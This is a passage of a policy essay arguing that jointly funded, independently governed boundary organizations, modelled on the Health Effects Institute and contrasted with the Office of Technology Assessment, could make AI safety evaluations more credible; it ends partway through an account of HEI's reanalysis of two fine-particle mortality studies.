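# Jointly governed boundary organizations as a model for credible AI safety evaluation

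## What a boundary organization is, and why AI evaluations are hard to trust

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train them, called developers, also run many of the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments, customers and the public rely on the results when deciding whether a model is fit to release, buy or leave unregulated.

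AI safety evaluations are hard to trust because the developer has almost everything a tester needs, including the model, the training data, usage records and most of the expertise. It also has a great deal of money at stake in the results. Outsiders can test only what the developer gives them access to, and only for as long as it allows. The public therefore has to choose between tests that the developer ran and tests that someone else ran on the developer's terms. When the developer also picks and pays the outside tester, the arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from the credit rating business. Even without any cheating, a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be agreeable, and readers who know that will discount even an honest report.

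Government testing removes the payment problem, but agencies still need the developers' cooperation, and governments have their own stakes in AI. Another option is a body funded jointly by government and industry but run independently of both. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has been funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers since 1980. Scholars of science policy class it as a boundary organization, a body that sits between science and politics, has members from both, and is separately accountable to each. The agencies or companies that pay for such a body's work are called its sponsors.

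### Boundary work

The idea of a boundary organization grew out of "boundary-work", a concept from the sociology of science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used the term for how scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities. He studied how they draw that line, whereas philosophers had long looked for the quality that separates science from everything else. Scientists pick out certain qualities of science and contrast them with a rival activity, which helps them win authority, money, jobs and freedom from political interference.

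One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and faced two groups of rivals. Clergymen claimed authority over natural events, and credited the nation's prayers when Prince Edward recovered from typhoid. Engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done so without help from scientific research. Tyndall stressed different qualities of science against each group. Gieryn concluded that science has no fixed boundary and that people redraw it to suit their purposes.

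The same thing can happen when a company releases a model. The decision depends partly on a technical question, how much the model helps a novice make a weapon, and partly on a political one, how much help is tolerable. A developer that presents the whole decision as a technical finding has moved the line between technical and political questions in its own favour.

The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientific committees that advise US regulators. *Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000) recounts her finding that policy making became harder where scientists and officials insisted on strictly separating the two kinds of question, and easier where they let the line blur. David Guston, a political scientist, accepted the finding but saw a danger in it, since nobody could say how much blurring was useful and how much was destructive. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental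 Policy and Science* (2001), he named two risks, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics. He proposed boundary organizations as a way to keep the blurred line stable.

### Guston's three criteria

Guston's first case study was a technology transfer office at the US National Institutes of Health, which turns government research into patents and licences. In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (1999), he argued that the office kept relations between politicians and scientists stable by serving both scientists and politicians, who wanted measurable returns from research. That December he gathered environmental policy scholars at Rutgers University to see whether the idea held elsewhere. The resulting *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2000), by Guston, William Clark and colleagues, sets out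 three criteria.

A boundary organization must first give both sides the chance to make and use what sociologists call boundary objects, which people from different worlds can each use for their own ends. A patent, for example, gives a scientist proof of having been first and a politician a measure of productive research. Guston adds "standardized packages", which are sturdier and change how both sides work. One example is a model contract for research between government scientists and private firms. An agreed test protocol for AI could also serve both sides. A developer could use the result to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator could use it to decide whether to step in.

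The second criterion is that people from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them. The third is that the organization is separately accountable to each side.

Many bodies could meet the first two criteria. A developer could set up an advisory council of professors and former officials, have it approve a testing protocol, and still appoint and dismiss every member. Any protection the model offers must therefore come mainly from the third criterion.

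### Why two principals might be better than one

Guston took the reasoning behind that criterion from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal who cannot do a task alone hands it to an agent, who knows more about the work than the principal and may want different things.

Two problems follow. The first is hidden information, or adverse selection, where the principal cannot tell before the deal which agent is the right one. Guston's example is health insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to need it. The second is hidden behaviour, or moral hazard, where the principal cannot see what the agent does after the deal. Fire insurance, for example, gives the owner of a failing building a reason to burn it down. Principals respond with incentives and monitoring, as when insurers send investigators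 to find out how a fire began.

Both problems arise in AI evaluation. An agency that hires a testing firm may be unable to judge whether the firm is competent. Once the work starts, the agency cannot easily see whether the testers tried hard to make the model misbehave or stopped early to stay on good terms with the developer. The public is even worse off under issuer-pays, because the developer is the principal and the public has no contract with anyone.

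Under joint governance, an agency and a group of developers might each pay half of an evaluator's budget and have to agree on its board. If the evaluator shades its findings towards one side, the other has a motive to object and money to withdraw. Each sponsor therefore does some of the monitoring that the other would otherwise have to pay for, and the evaluator's safest course is to produce work that neither can fault. Guston and colleagues describe this logic as "almost Madisonian", after James Madison, the American founder who wanted rival interests to check one another. In their account, a boundary organization is stable because it answers to opposed authorities, whereas other organizations seek stability by shielding themselves from authority.

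This argument holds only if the sponsors' interests conflict and each sponsor needs the organization enough to tolerate findings it dislikes. If officials and developers both want good news, perhaps because both want the national industry to stay ahead, they will act as a single sponsor. An evaluator can also satisfy both sponsors by doing excellent work on questions that trouble neither.

### How well the claim has held up

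Guston called the Rutgers workshop a "plausibility probe", a search for organizations that fit the criteria, with formal testing left for later. It covered five candidates, including the Health Effects Institute, the US agricultural extension service and a subsidiary body of the UN climate convention. All five were still running, and without failed organizations for comparison, the workshop could not show that dual accountability is what keeps an organization running. Some participants also had close ties to the cases. Charles Powers, who wrote a commentary, had helped found the Health Effects Institute.

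One contributor, Clark Miller, who studied the climate body, rejected the model outright. He objected that it treats science and politics as two separate and fairly uniform domains, when institutions mix them in many different ways. He preferred to ask which functions each institution performs, an approach he called hybrid management. His objection applies to AI, where science is hardly an independent side because much of the leading research happens inside companies with a stake in the results. The natural opposed principals for an AI evaluator are governments and developers, with independent scientists doing the work between them. That stretches Guston's definition, but the Health Effects Institute, whose principals are a regulator and an industry, stretches it in the same way.

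Later work gives the criteria some support. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, identified stakeholder participation, governance and the use of boundary objects as especially important. But Guston was a co-author, and the evidence came from international agricultural research programmes, where researchers and farmers mostly want the same thing, whereas a regulator and the firms it regulates often want different things.

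The Office of Technology Assessment, which Guston used to illustrate the theory, is also its hardest case. Congress created the office in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the law gave the office a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber, plus a nonvoting director. The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Guston, who had once worked there, credited its reputation for neutrality to this accountability to both parties, which meant staff had to negotiate partisan differences in every study and deliver something either party could use.

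Then Republicans won Congress, and the office closed on September 29, 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*. Guston attributed the closure mainly to budget politics. The Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2020) likewise calls the saving "largely symbolic", and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also names political symbolism as by far the main reason. The office's last full budget was only about $21 million, which fits that reading. Its critics in Congress gave another reason, that it duplicated other agencies' work. But Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, shows that opponents had made much the same complaint before the office existed, so it was hardly a judgment of the office's performance.

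If the office's closure was symbolic, it counts against the theory in one respect, because double accountability was supposed to keep an organization stable against outside forces and did not do so here. The office's structure suggests why. Both parties sat on the board, but all the money came from a single congressional appropriation, which a majority could end. The House did not even appoint its members to the board in the office's final Congress. Scientists had only an advisory council, whose public members the board chose, and had no control over the budget. The office was therefore accountable to both parties but barely to scientists. It had enough supporters to make several votes on its survival close. Splitting board seats evenly may keep one side from biasing the work, but it does not prevent a sponsor from closing the organization on its own.

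### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Sound science is only part of what makes people act on a finding. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, separate three judgments that an audience makes:

- Credibility is whether the information seems scientifically plausible and technically adequate. An evaluation of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen lacks it if no biologist helped to design the tasks.
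- Salience is whether the information bears on a decision that the audience has to make. A flawless evaluation that arrives three months after the model's release lacks it for anyone deciding whether to permit the release.
- Legitimacy is whether the process seems fair and takes account of the interests of those affected. An evaluation lacks it if the developer alone set the pass mark.

Cash and colleagues argue that salience, credibility and legitimacy each have a threshold, and that falling below any one of them can make the effort fail, however well it does on the others. The Office of Technology Assessment shows how an organization can do well on one and be criticized on the others. Even the conservative Heritage Foundation praised its quality control in 1984. But its reports typically took 18 months to two years, and a former chairman of the House science committee complained that they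 too often came well after the decisions. Others suspected bias, which one scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought unsurprising, given that one party had dominated Congress for most of the office's life. An AI evaluator that took 18 months might report on a model that its developer had already replaced.

The three also conflict with each other. Involving officials in the planning helps researchers ask useful questions, but it can make the science look political. Keeping officials out protects the researchers' credibility, but makes them more likely to study questions that nobody needs answered. Most people cannot check credibility for themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how the work was done and whether the organization has been right before. Few outsiders can repeat AI evaluations, so the public may have little else to go on.

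The framework is based on case studies of water management, crop research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed, claims only that efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they strengthen all three at once. None of these cases involved a company paying for tests of its own product, so for AI the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a prediction.

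### Capture

A body is captured when it was meant to serve the public but has come to serve a party with a stake in its findings. The familiar example is a company pressing researchers to soften a result. Agenda capture is harder to see because it works through the choice of questions, so a reviewer could check every report and find nothing wrong. For example, an evaluator could test rigorously every year whether AI models help with biological weapons, but never study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers because its sponsors would rather it did not.

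Government sponsors can also have interests that make an evaluation hard to trust. A sponsor may want its own country's developers to win, may have bought the models for its army, or may have announced a policy that an unfavorable finding would undermine. Introducing the Rutgers workshop, Clark noted that in UN negotiations over the ozone layer, other countries presumed that scientific information was tainted by the interests of the state that produced it. Researchers can capture an evaluation body too. Guston cites the science policy scholar Arie Rip, who argued that research councils gain some independence from having two patrons, the state and the scientific community, but also described scientists capturing the councils.

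The Office of Technology Assessment shows how early a government can settle the agenda. Its first champions in Congress wanted a body to warn of the harm new technologies might do. Industry leaders feared that it would amount to regulation, and critics mocked the plan as "technology arrestment". Kunkle recounts that the bill's sponsors then stressed the value of information to Congress instead. The office could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair or its own board, or on the director's initiative in consultation with that board. "Capture" may be too strong a word, since elected politicians had every right to set those limits, but a technology that no committee chair wished to examine was unlikely to be studied, however neutral the staff.

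Having two sponsors does not solve this problem, since both may prefer to avoid the same question. In his closing remarks at the workshop, Clark called for outside reviewers to check whether one of the organization's principals has "stolen the agenda". He considered setting up such a review one of the difficult design problems.

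## The Health Effects Institute: how it is funded and governed

### Origins

The Health Effects Institute grew out of a dispute in the late 1970s between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and makers of cars, trucks and engines. They disagreed about how much pollution vehicles could emit and about the health research behind the limits. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and to require manufacturers to show that their products did not.

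Terry Keating, an EPA official who described the institute for the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, thought this arrangement put a heavy burden on the companies but gave the agency little reason to trust their tests.

Critics also attacked the EPA's own research. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, recounts how they faulted the agency for poorly validated methods, missing control groups and a lack of competent peer review. Companies and environmental groups could contest its scientific choices before advisory committees and in court, so the agency often looked like another party to the dispute. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes the studies of those years as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Greenbaum was the institute's president when he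 wrote this, but Jasanoff, who had no such tie, gives a similar account.

Charles Powers, a vice president of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA office responsible for vehicles, proposed an independent institute that would give regulators and industry the best available science on vehicle pollution and health. The companies needed evidence that the EPA would accept, and the EPA needed evidence that they would find hard to attack. Powers and Walsh took the idea to the heads of the big car companies, who discussed it with the EPA Administrator in 1978 and 1979. The institute opened in 1980.

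The new institute had no track record, so its founders relied on the reputations of well-known people to give it credibility. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, became the first chair of the board and stayed until 2001. The presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs joined him on the board.

### Money, board and committees

The institute's core funding, the regular money for its general programme, comes in equal shares from the EPA and the vehicle industry. Because the split is even, neither side can claim to own the institute or easily accuse the other of having bought it. In the institute's first two decades, each side paid about $3 million a year. The total hardly changed in that time, which Keating attributed to the lack of any provision for an increase in the founding agreement. The EPA has said that the industry's half comes from 28 companies that make or sell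 vehicles or engines in the United States. The institute's 2025 annual report lists 19, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen.

The EPA Administrator and the industry must also agree on the board's members, who cannot be current employees of a sponsor. Each side can therefore block candidates it considers hostile to it or loyal to the other side. Once the members take their seats, the sponsors have no say in what the board does. At the Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, the politicians who received the reports also sat on the board. In 2025 the institute's eleven board members included several medical and public health professors, a former state environmental official and, as chair, Richard Meserve, a lawyer who once headed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

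The board appoints the scientists who serve on the committees, and the sponsors cannot veto these appointments. The Research Committee decides what to study, chooses the researchers through open competition and supervises their work. The Review Committee judges the results and has no part in choosing or supervising the studies. The board also sets up special panels, some to review everything published on a subject and others to carry out reanalyses, which are independent checks of finished studies using the original data.

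Committee members cannot work for a sponsor. They also must not have shown "a lack of objectivity" in their field, Greenbaum (2012) told a House subcommittee in his testimony, *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*. But he warned against applying such tests too rigidly, because many of the best experts have taken money from industry or the EPA at some point. He would exclude them only for a real and current conflict of interest. That leaves much to the board's judgment, which is one reason the sponsors' joint approval of the board matters.

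A truck maker that wanted the Health Effects Institute to reach a more favorable conclusion about diesel exhaust would need several years and a lot of luck. It could object to a candidate for the board, but the EPA would have to accept the replacement. The new board member would then have to persuade the rest of the board to appoint sympathetic scientists to the Research Committee, and those scientists would have to pick a compliant research team. Even then, the Review Committee could publish a critique of the team's report.

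### One study from plan to report

The Health Effects Institute's work starts with a five-year plan. For the current one, the institute spent more than a year consulting its sponsors, other officials and companies, campaign groups and researchers, according to its *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025). The previous plan, for 2020 to 2025, had four themes, including "accountability", the institute's word for research on whether measures to clean the air improve health.

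The pandemic was not in that plan, but lockdowns gave researchers a way to study the question. In May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the institute invited proposals on air pollution and COVID-19. One of the five studies that followed, led by Kai Chen of the Yale School of Public Health, examined how the fall in pollution during the early 2020 lockdowns affected deaths.

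A proposal like Chen's begins with a request for applications, which the Research Committee and the institute's staff write. Sponsors often suggest topics and comment on drafts, but they have no influence on a study after that. Outside experts score the applications. The committee then considers whether the highest-ranked ones are good science, answer the request, and add to the rest of the programme. It recommends its choices to the board, which checks how the committee reached them before approving the money.

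The institute then signs a contract with the researchers, which Keating thought unusual. The contract gives the institute more control than an ordinary research grant would, letting it shape the scope of the work, define what the researchers must deliver and bring separate teams together. While the study runs, the Research Committee reads progress reports and checks the team's quality control plan. If a study involves human subjects, or regulators are likely to use it, outside auditors inspect it midway and again at the end.

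When the researchers finish, they present their results to the Research Committee and send a full report to the Review Committee. Outside specialists comment on the report first, and then the Review Committee makes its own assessment and asks for revisions. It also writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses and what the results mean for science and regulation. The board approves how the institute handled the study, and the institute publishes the report and commentary together, free of charge.

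The institute published Chen's report in March 2025, almost five years after asking for proposals. A study of air pollution and COVID-19 in California was still under review at the end of that year. The Office of Technology Assessment drew complaints for taking up to two years, but its staff mostly analysed existing knowledge, while Chen's team had to do new research. The institute can evidently start quickly when it wants to, but careful research and two rounds of scrutiny still take years.

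### What the rules prevent

Researchers may publish in any journal, but they must also give the institute a report of every analysis they ran, including those that found no effect. Greenbaum pointed out that journals prefer studies that find an effect, so someone who read only the journals could overestimate a pollutant's harm. The rule also prevents sponsors from suppressing a study that finds harm.

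The contract also entitles the institute to all the data behind a study. Without that right, reviewers would have to trust the researchers' summary and could miss errors or fabrication in the underlying records. Patient confidentiality limits what the institute can release publicly, and it can share data with other scientists only when its researchers fully own the data. Since the mid-1990s, it has had a formal policy of helping outsiders get access in those cases.

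At least two biostatisticians take part in each review. For major projects, the institute also requires a written plan for the statistical analysis before the work begins. The effects of air pollution can be small and hard to separate from those of poverty, smoking or weather, so a researcher who tries enough statistical models may find a false effect or miss a real one. The plan makes it easier to see when someone has changed methods, and two biostatisticians are more likely than one to notice.

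People who have picked a study and supervised it for years tend to want it to succeed. Because the two committees are separate, the Review Committee has no such attachment and can call a study disappointing without criticizing its own decision.

Finally, the institute takes no policy positions. It has studied diesel exhaust for decades but does not recommend a limit on it. Greenbaum explained that the board worried that if the institute called for a stricter standard, readers might suspect that any later study supporting the standard was meant to defend the institute's earlier position. The Review Committee can still explain how a finding bears on a regulation, which gives policymakers some help in using the results.

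None of these rules governs which questions make it into the plan. The committees set the final priorities after hearing from the sponsors, who use the plan to decide every five years whether to renew their funding. A committee that ignored what the sponsors wanted would risk losing that funding, so agenda capture could occur when the priorities are set.

The institute's record offers some reassurance about its independence. In 2010 one of its panels published a large review of research on traffic pollution, which found strong evidence that the pollution makes asthma worse in children. Car companies had helped fund the institute, though so had the EPA, which had an obvious interest in the question. The record would not reveal a topic that went unstudied because neither sponsor wanted it studied.

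### Outside assessments

Most accounts of how well these rules work come from the institute or its sponsors. Keating later managed the EPA's grant to the institute. Outside assessments therefore carry more weight. The first important one came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined the institute's structure and internal controls, the quality of its research, its effect on disputes and its value for money. Officials at the EPA and in industry told the GAO that the institute's work was objective, credible and of high quality. These two sponsors distrusted each other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than praise from funders usually is, but it doesn't show whether environmental groups or the public shared their view. The GAO saw no reason to stop the funding, and Jasanoff quotes its conclusion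 that the institute had "made progress in establishing itself as an independent, objective, and credible sponsor".

The GAO's assessment came early, when the institute had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed only four. That was too few to show whether it could settle disputes. The GAO also noted that the EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it spent. This was because industry paid half the cost, and it does not show that the institute did the research cheaply.

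The GAO's finding on relevance was less favorable. The EPA, which was paying half the cost, rated at least 44 percent of the institute's research as highly relevant to current regulation and policy, so up to 56 percent may have fallen short of that top rating. The GAO suggested that the agency and the institute discuss projects more openly so that they could agree on more of them.

A better test of the institute's effect on disputes came three years later. The EPA had relied on carbon monoxide research by a consultant, Wilbert Aronow, until problems with his work came to light. It then asked the institute for a new study. Researchers at several centres measured how carbon monoxide affected people with heart disease during exercise, and published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1989. Jasanoff reports that the study caused no political controversy, despite this history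 and the study's importance for regulation. Members of Congress noticed, and set aside $2 million in the EPA's 1989 budget for the institute to research asbestos. The institute set up a similar but separate nonprofit, funded by an EPA grant and matching money from industry.

The EPA chose the institute to study a subject on which the agency's own evidence had just been discredited, and the industry did not attack the result. One such case does not prove that joint funding ends disputes, and the study may have been well received because it was good.

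The complaint about relevance came up again in 1993, when the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute. Its reviewers found that the research was high quality but too often lacked relevance and came too late. They wanted a more varied research agenda, a strategic plan, better relations with sponsors, and leaders and staff who understood the people using the work. They also suggested that the institute find sponsors outside the car industry and insist less on balanced funding.

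Some of this advice risked weakening the institute's main strength, because closer relations with sponsors make it easier to choose useful questions but also give sponsors more chances to steer its work. The institute widened its board, looked beyond vehicles to other sources of pollution, brought in new sponsors and urged its staff to talk to more outside researchers. It also began to reanalyse existing data, which led to its best-known work, a check of the Harvard Six Cities study of air pollution and deaths. But it kept an even split between the EPA and vehicle makers as the rule for funding its core programme.

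The changes seem to have made the institute's research more relevant. By the institute's count, the EPA cited 38 of its reports in the latest scientific assessments of four major types of air pollutant, which inform national air quality standards. Chen's study suggests that pace is still a problem.

Auditors have also found fault with the institute's bookkeeping. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Reported Outlays Under EPA Grant R828112-01* (2005) questioned about $2 million of spending under an $18.75 million grant because of missing documentation. That is a large sum for an organization of this size, but the finding did not call the science into question.

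### Extending the model to oil and gas

The institute now runs three separately funded programmes. The original one, Environment and Health, relies on funding from the EPA and vehicle makers. Global Initiatives works mainly in Asia and Africa with money from foundations and development agencies. HEI Energy applies the institute's model to another industry in conflict with its neighbours and regulators.

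As fracking spread, the Health Effects Institute formed a committee on the subject in 2015 and launched the HEI Energy programme in 2019. The EPA, the oil and gas industry and private foundations fund it. HEI Energy's *Our mission* promises the same protections as the institute's original programme, including a board with no ties to sponsors, scientists vetted for conflicts of interest, and no policy advocacy. HEI Energy has its own research and review committees, so air pollution experts do not have to judge groundwater studies.

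It funded its first studies in 2022 and published its first research reports in 2025. The results did not fully favor either side. A team led by Jeffrey Collett of Colorado State University found that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit nearby residents' harmful exposures. Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto and colleagues found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around their study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. In Pennsylvania, researchers found small increases in barium and strontium in some drinking water, which they linked to leaks or spills.

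These studies measure what people might breathe or drink, but not yet whether anyone became ill, which is the question most likely to cause conflict. HEI Energy has shown that the model can attract a second industry and produce findings that the industry may dislike. It has not yet faced the kind of dispute that made the original programme's reputation.

### The accounts and the current grant

The Health Effects Institute's 2025 annual report appears to show a sharp change in what the EPA pays for. The institute's financial year ends in June.

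| Income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.30m | $2.22m |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38m | $5.14m |
| Industry contributions | $5.27m | $5.25m |
| Other non-federal grants and contracts | $0.87m | $0.48m |
| Other income | $0.14m | $0.16m |
| Total | $12.97m | $13.25m |

EPA funding for the core programme fell by almost half, while its funding for energy research more than doubled. At least part of this change seems to reflect the timing of the grants rather than a shift in the agency's support from research on vehicle pollution to research on energy.

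The core programme's previous grant was worth $25 million and ended on March 31, 2025, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The next one started on September 1, so the accounts to June 2025 include only nine months of EPA core funding. At the previous year's rate, those nine months would have brought in about $3.2 million, which means the gap between grants explains roughly half of the fall. The rest may reflect a grant running down in its final months, since the institute also had $6.4 million in costs not yet billed to grants in June 2024 and none a year later.

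The energy money follows a different timetable. SamSearch (2024), a site that tracks federal contracts, records that on December 5, 2024, the EPA gave notice that it intended to award the institute a new energy contract without competition, on the grounds that only one supplier could do the work. SweetSpot's *Research Partnership*, which reproduces the notice, puts the value at up to $15 million over five years, starting in the second half of 2025. That was too late to affect the accounts to June. The annual report misprints the energy programme's spending, but its totals imply a rise from about $3.1 million to $4.4 million. Earlier agreements must have funded this increase, which probably came about because the first studies were nearing completion.

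So the accounts alone do not show the EPA abandoning the core programme. Its combined grants and contracts to the institute rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million. The new core grant is more worrying. It is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, which republishes federal spending records. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* shows that the previous two grants were worth $25 million each. The EPA has cut its commitment by 40 percent, to an average of $3 million a year, which is about what it paid in the 1990s, without adjusting for inflation.

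The spending record doesn't include a reason for the cut, but the EPA was reducing its research overall. Reilly (2025), in *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence*, reported that the agency had cancelled research grants midway because they no longer fitted the administration's priorities. The agency also planned to dissolve its Office of Research and Development, which had managed its partnership with the institute. The new grant comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the rules on air pollution. Given these cuts, keeping 60 percent of the money may count as a success for the institute, but its government sponsor is now the part of the agency with the most direct stake in the findings.

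The grant does not change the institute's structure. The Research Committee still chooses the studies by competition, the Review Committee writes its commentaries, and the board gives final approval. The institute expects to issue one request for applications a year and to fund 20 to 40 studies in all. The EPA has filed the grant under three of its official goals: clean air, land and water; "American energy dominance"; and the protection of American car jobs. The last two seem unrelated to research into whether car exhaust makes people ill. They do not give anyone at the EPA a vote on the findings, but they suggest how officials had to justify the money.

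The even split is harder to preserve. The founders' rules protect the committees from a sponsor who wants to influence the science, but they do not require a sponsor to keep paying its half. If industry contributions stay near $5.25 million, they will far exceed the EPA's average core payment. This comparison is rough because the accounts do not separate vehicle makers' money from that of oil and gas companies. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page now describes its funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry as "typically" balanced.

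The institute also spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million in mid-2025. Donors had restricted most of what remained to particular uses, leaving about $2.1 million that the institute could spend freely. The institute was still inviting researchers to apply for new funding in November 2026, according to its *Announcements* (2026), and the EPA's current grant runs until August 2030.

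## The Health Effects Institute under pressure: two disputed sets of results

The Health Effects Institute made its reputation in a dispute over fine particles, which are specks of pollution less than 2.5 micrometres across that come largely from burning fuel. In the 1990s two large studies linked them to early deaths. The EPA used the results to justify new limits, and industry and members of Congress demanded the data. The institute organized an independent check, which took three years and largely upheld the studies. In 2002, researchers found an error in another particle study, which the institute itself had funded.

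### Two studies and a demand for the data

The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults in six cities, including Portage, Wisconsin, and Steubenville, Ohio, for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjusting for age, sex, smoking, body mass, education and work. They had a random sample of residents and measured the pollution themselves, but they could compare only six cities.

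Arden Pope and colleagues published the American Cancer Society study in 1995. It covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities. Among the 50 cities with fine-particle data, mortality was 17 percent higher in the most polluted than in the least polluted. But the society had collected its data to study cancer, and its volunteers had signed up their own friends and relatives. The pollution data came from monitors that the EPA had set up for other purposes.

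Some other difference between the cities could explain gaps of this size. Critics suggested that people in dirtier places might smoke more or exercise less in ways the researchers had missed. Others doubted that a few years of pollution measurements could represent decades of exposure. These objections became politically important in 1997, when the EPA relied partly on the two studies to set its first limits on fine particles.

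The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports that industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists urged the EPA to get the data released, and that the EPA pressed Harvard and the society. Some argued that the public should see any federally funded data. But the researchers had promised confidentiality to participants, who had answered questions about their health, habits and jobs. The researchers had also given assurances to the National Death Index, which they used to trace deaths. Removing names might not have kept participants anonymous, since a date of death in a small town can identify someone.

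The promise protected the participants, but it meant that everyone else had to take the results on trust. In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at Harvard's public health school and one of the Six Cities authors, asked the institute to reanalyse the data. The American Cancer Society later made the same request.

### A team that both sides could accept

The institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project, under Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies but did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had already published doubts about the evidence. A separate advisory board included scientists from General Motors, Mobil, the EPA, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association. In June 1997 about 75 people,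 including the original authors and their critics, met to work out which questions a reanalysis should answer.

Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the work. Upton's panel checked the applicants for three kinds of conflict of interest: advocacy for or against the limits, close ties to the original authors, and a role in writing the EPA's review of the evidence. The panel chose a team mostly from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

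After months of negotiation, the parties signed an agreement on access to the data in March 1998. Harvard and the society kept ownership of their records. Krewski's team had to work on a secure computer system and return or destroy its copies at the end. The institute could show the new data to its reviewers if they agreed to keep it confidential, and it would publish all the methods and results. Critics therefore got answers to their questions without access to the records, and a similar arrangement might suit AI developers with confidential test data.

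The team published its plan for public comment in April 1998, before the analysis began. It later adjusted some analyses, but the published plan made it harder for anyone to choose tests that would give a preferred result. The original authors supplied data and explanations but took no part in the reanalysis, though they had the right to publish a reply. They later wrote that they had entered the project with "considerable trepidation", not knowing who would do the work or how far it would go.

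### The audit and the replication

Independent auditors first checked whether the computer files matched the original records. They drew random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study, enough to distinguish an error rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. The data were mostly accurate, but the auditors also found programming mistakes. One had cut short the follow-up of some people in the Six Cities study, losing about 1 percent of the total time observed, mostly in two of the cleaner cities. Others had excluded 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women from the American Cancer Society analysis. Correcting these mistakes generally raised the estimated risks slightly.

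The society had destroyed its paper forms after microfilming them and had lost its follow-up records in a move from New York to Atlanta. Nobody could audit its pollution figures, so Krewski's team built a new set from EPA databases. For the same 50 cities, the new figures implied a 14 percent difference in death rates rather than 18 percent. The original Six Cities pollution database had also disappeared, so the auditors used a reconstructed version. Their check was thorough, but they could not trace the data back to the raw measurements.

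The team then repeated the original calculations. Both sets of results are relative risks, which compare death rates in the most and least polluted cities. A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted cities. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Relative risk of death linked to fine particles | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
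|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| Reanalysis, same method | 1.28 (1.10–1.48) | 1.18 (1.10–1.27) |
| People who did not finish high school | 1.45 (1.13–1.85) | 1.35 (1.17–1.56) |
| People who finished high school only | 1.30 (0.98–1.73) | 1.23 (1.07–1.40) |
| People with more education | 0.97 (0.71–1.34) | 1.06 (0.95–1.17) |
| Adjusted for sulphur dioxide | – | 1.03 (0.95–1.13) |

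These figures compare air pollution levels that differed by 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre in the Six Cities study and 24.5 in the American Cancer Society study, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing. The first two rows settled the narrowest question, which was whether the original authors had calculated correctly from their data.

### Trying to make the result go away

Krewski's team looked for another explanation in the second phase. It added data on smoking, alcohol and marital status, and scored people's jobs for dirtiness on a scale from zero to six. None of this changed the estimates for overall deaths much, although the job records were poor, with an error rate of over 15 percent in the American Cancer Society study.

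Pollution fell over the years of the Six Cities study. When the team used each year's level instead of a long-term average, the relative risk dropped from 1.31 to 1.16 but remained statistically significant.

The team then tested 20 characteristics of the cities, such as income, unemployment, hospital beds, temperature and water hardness, using only the American Cancer Society data because the other study's six cities were too few. Most made little difference, but two lowered the relative risk. Adjusting for population growth cut it to 1.07, and adjusting for sulphur dioxide cut it to 1.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

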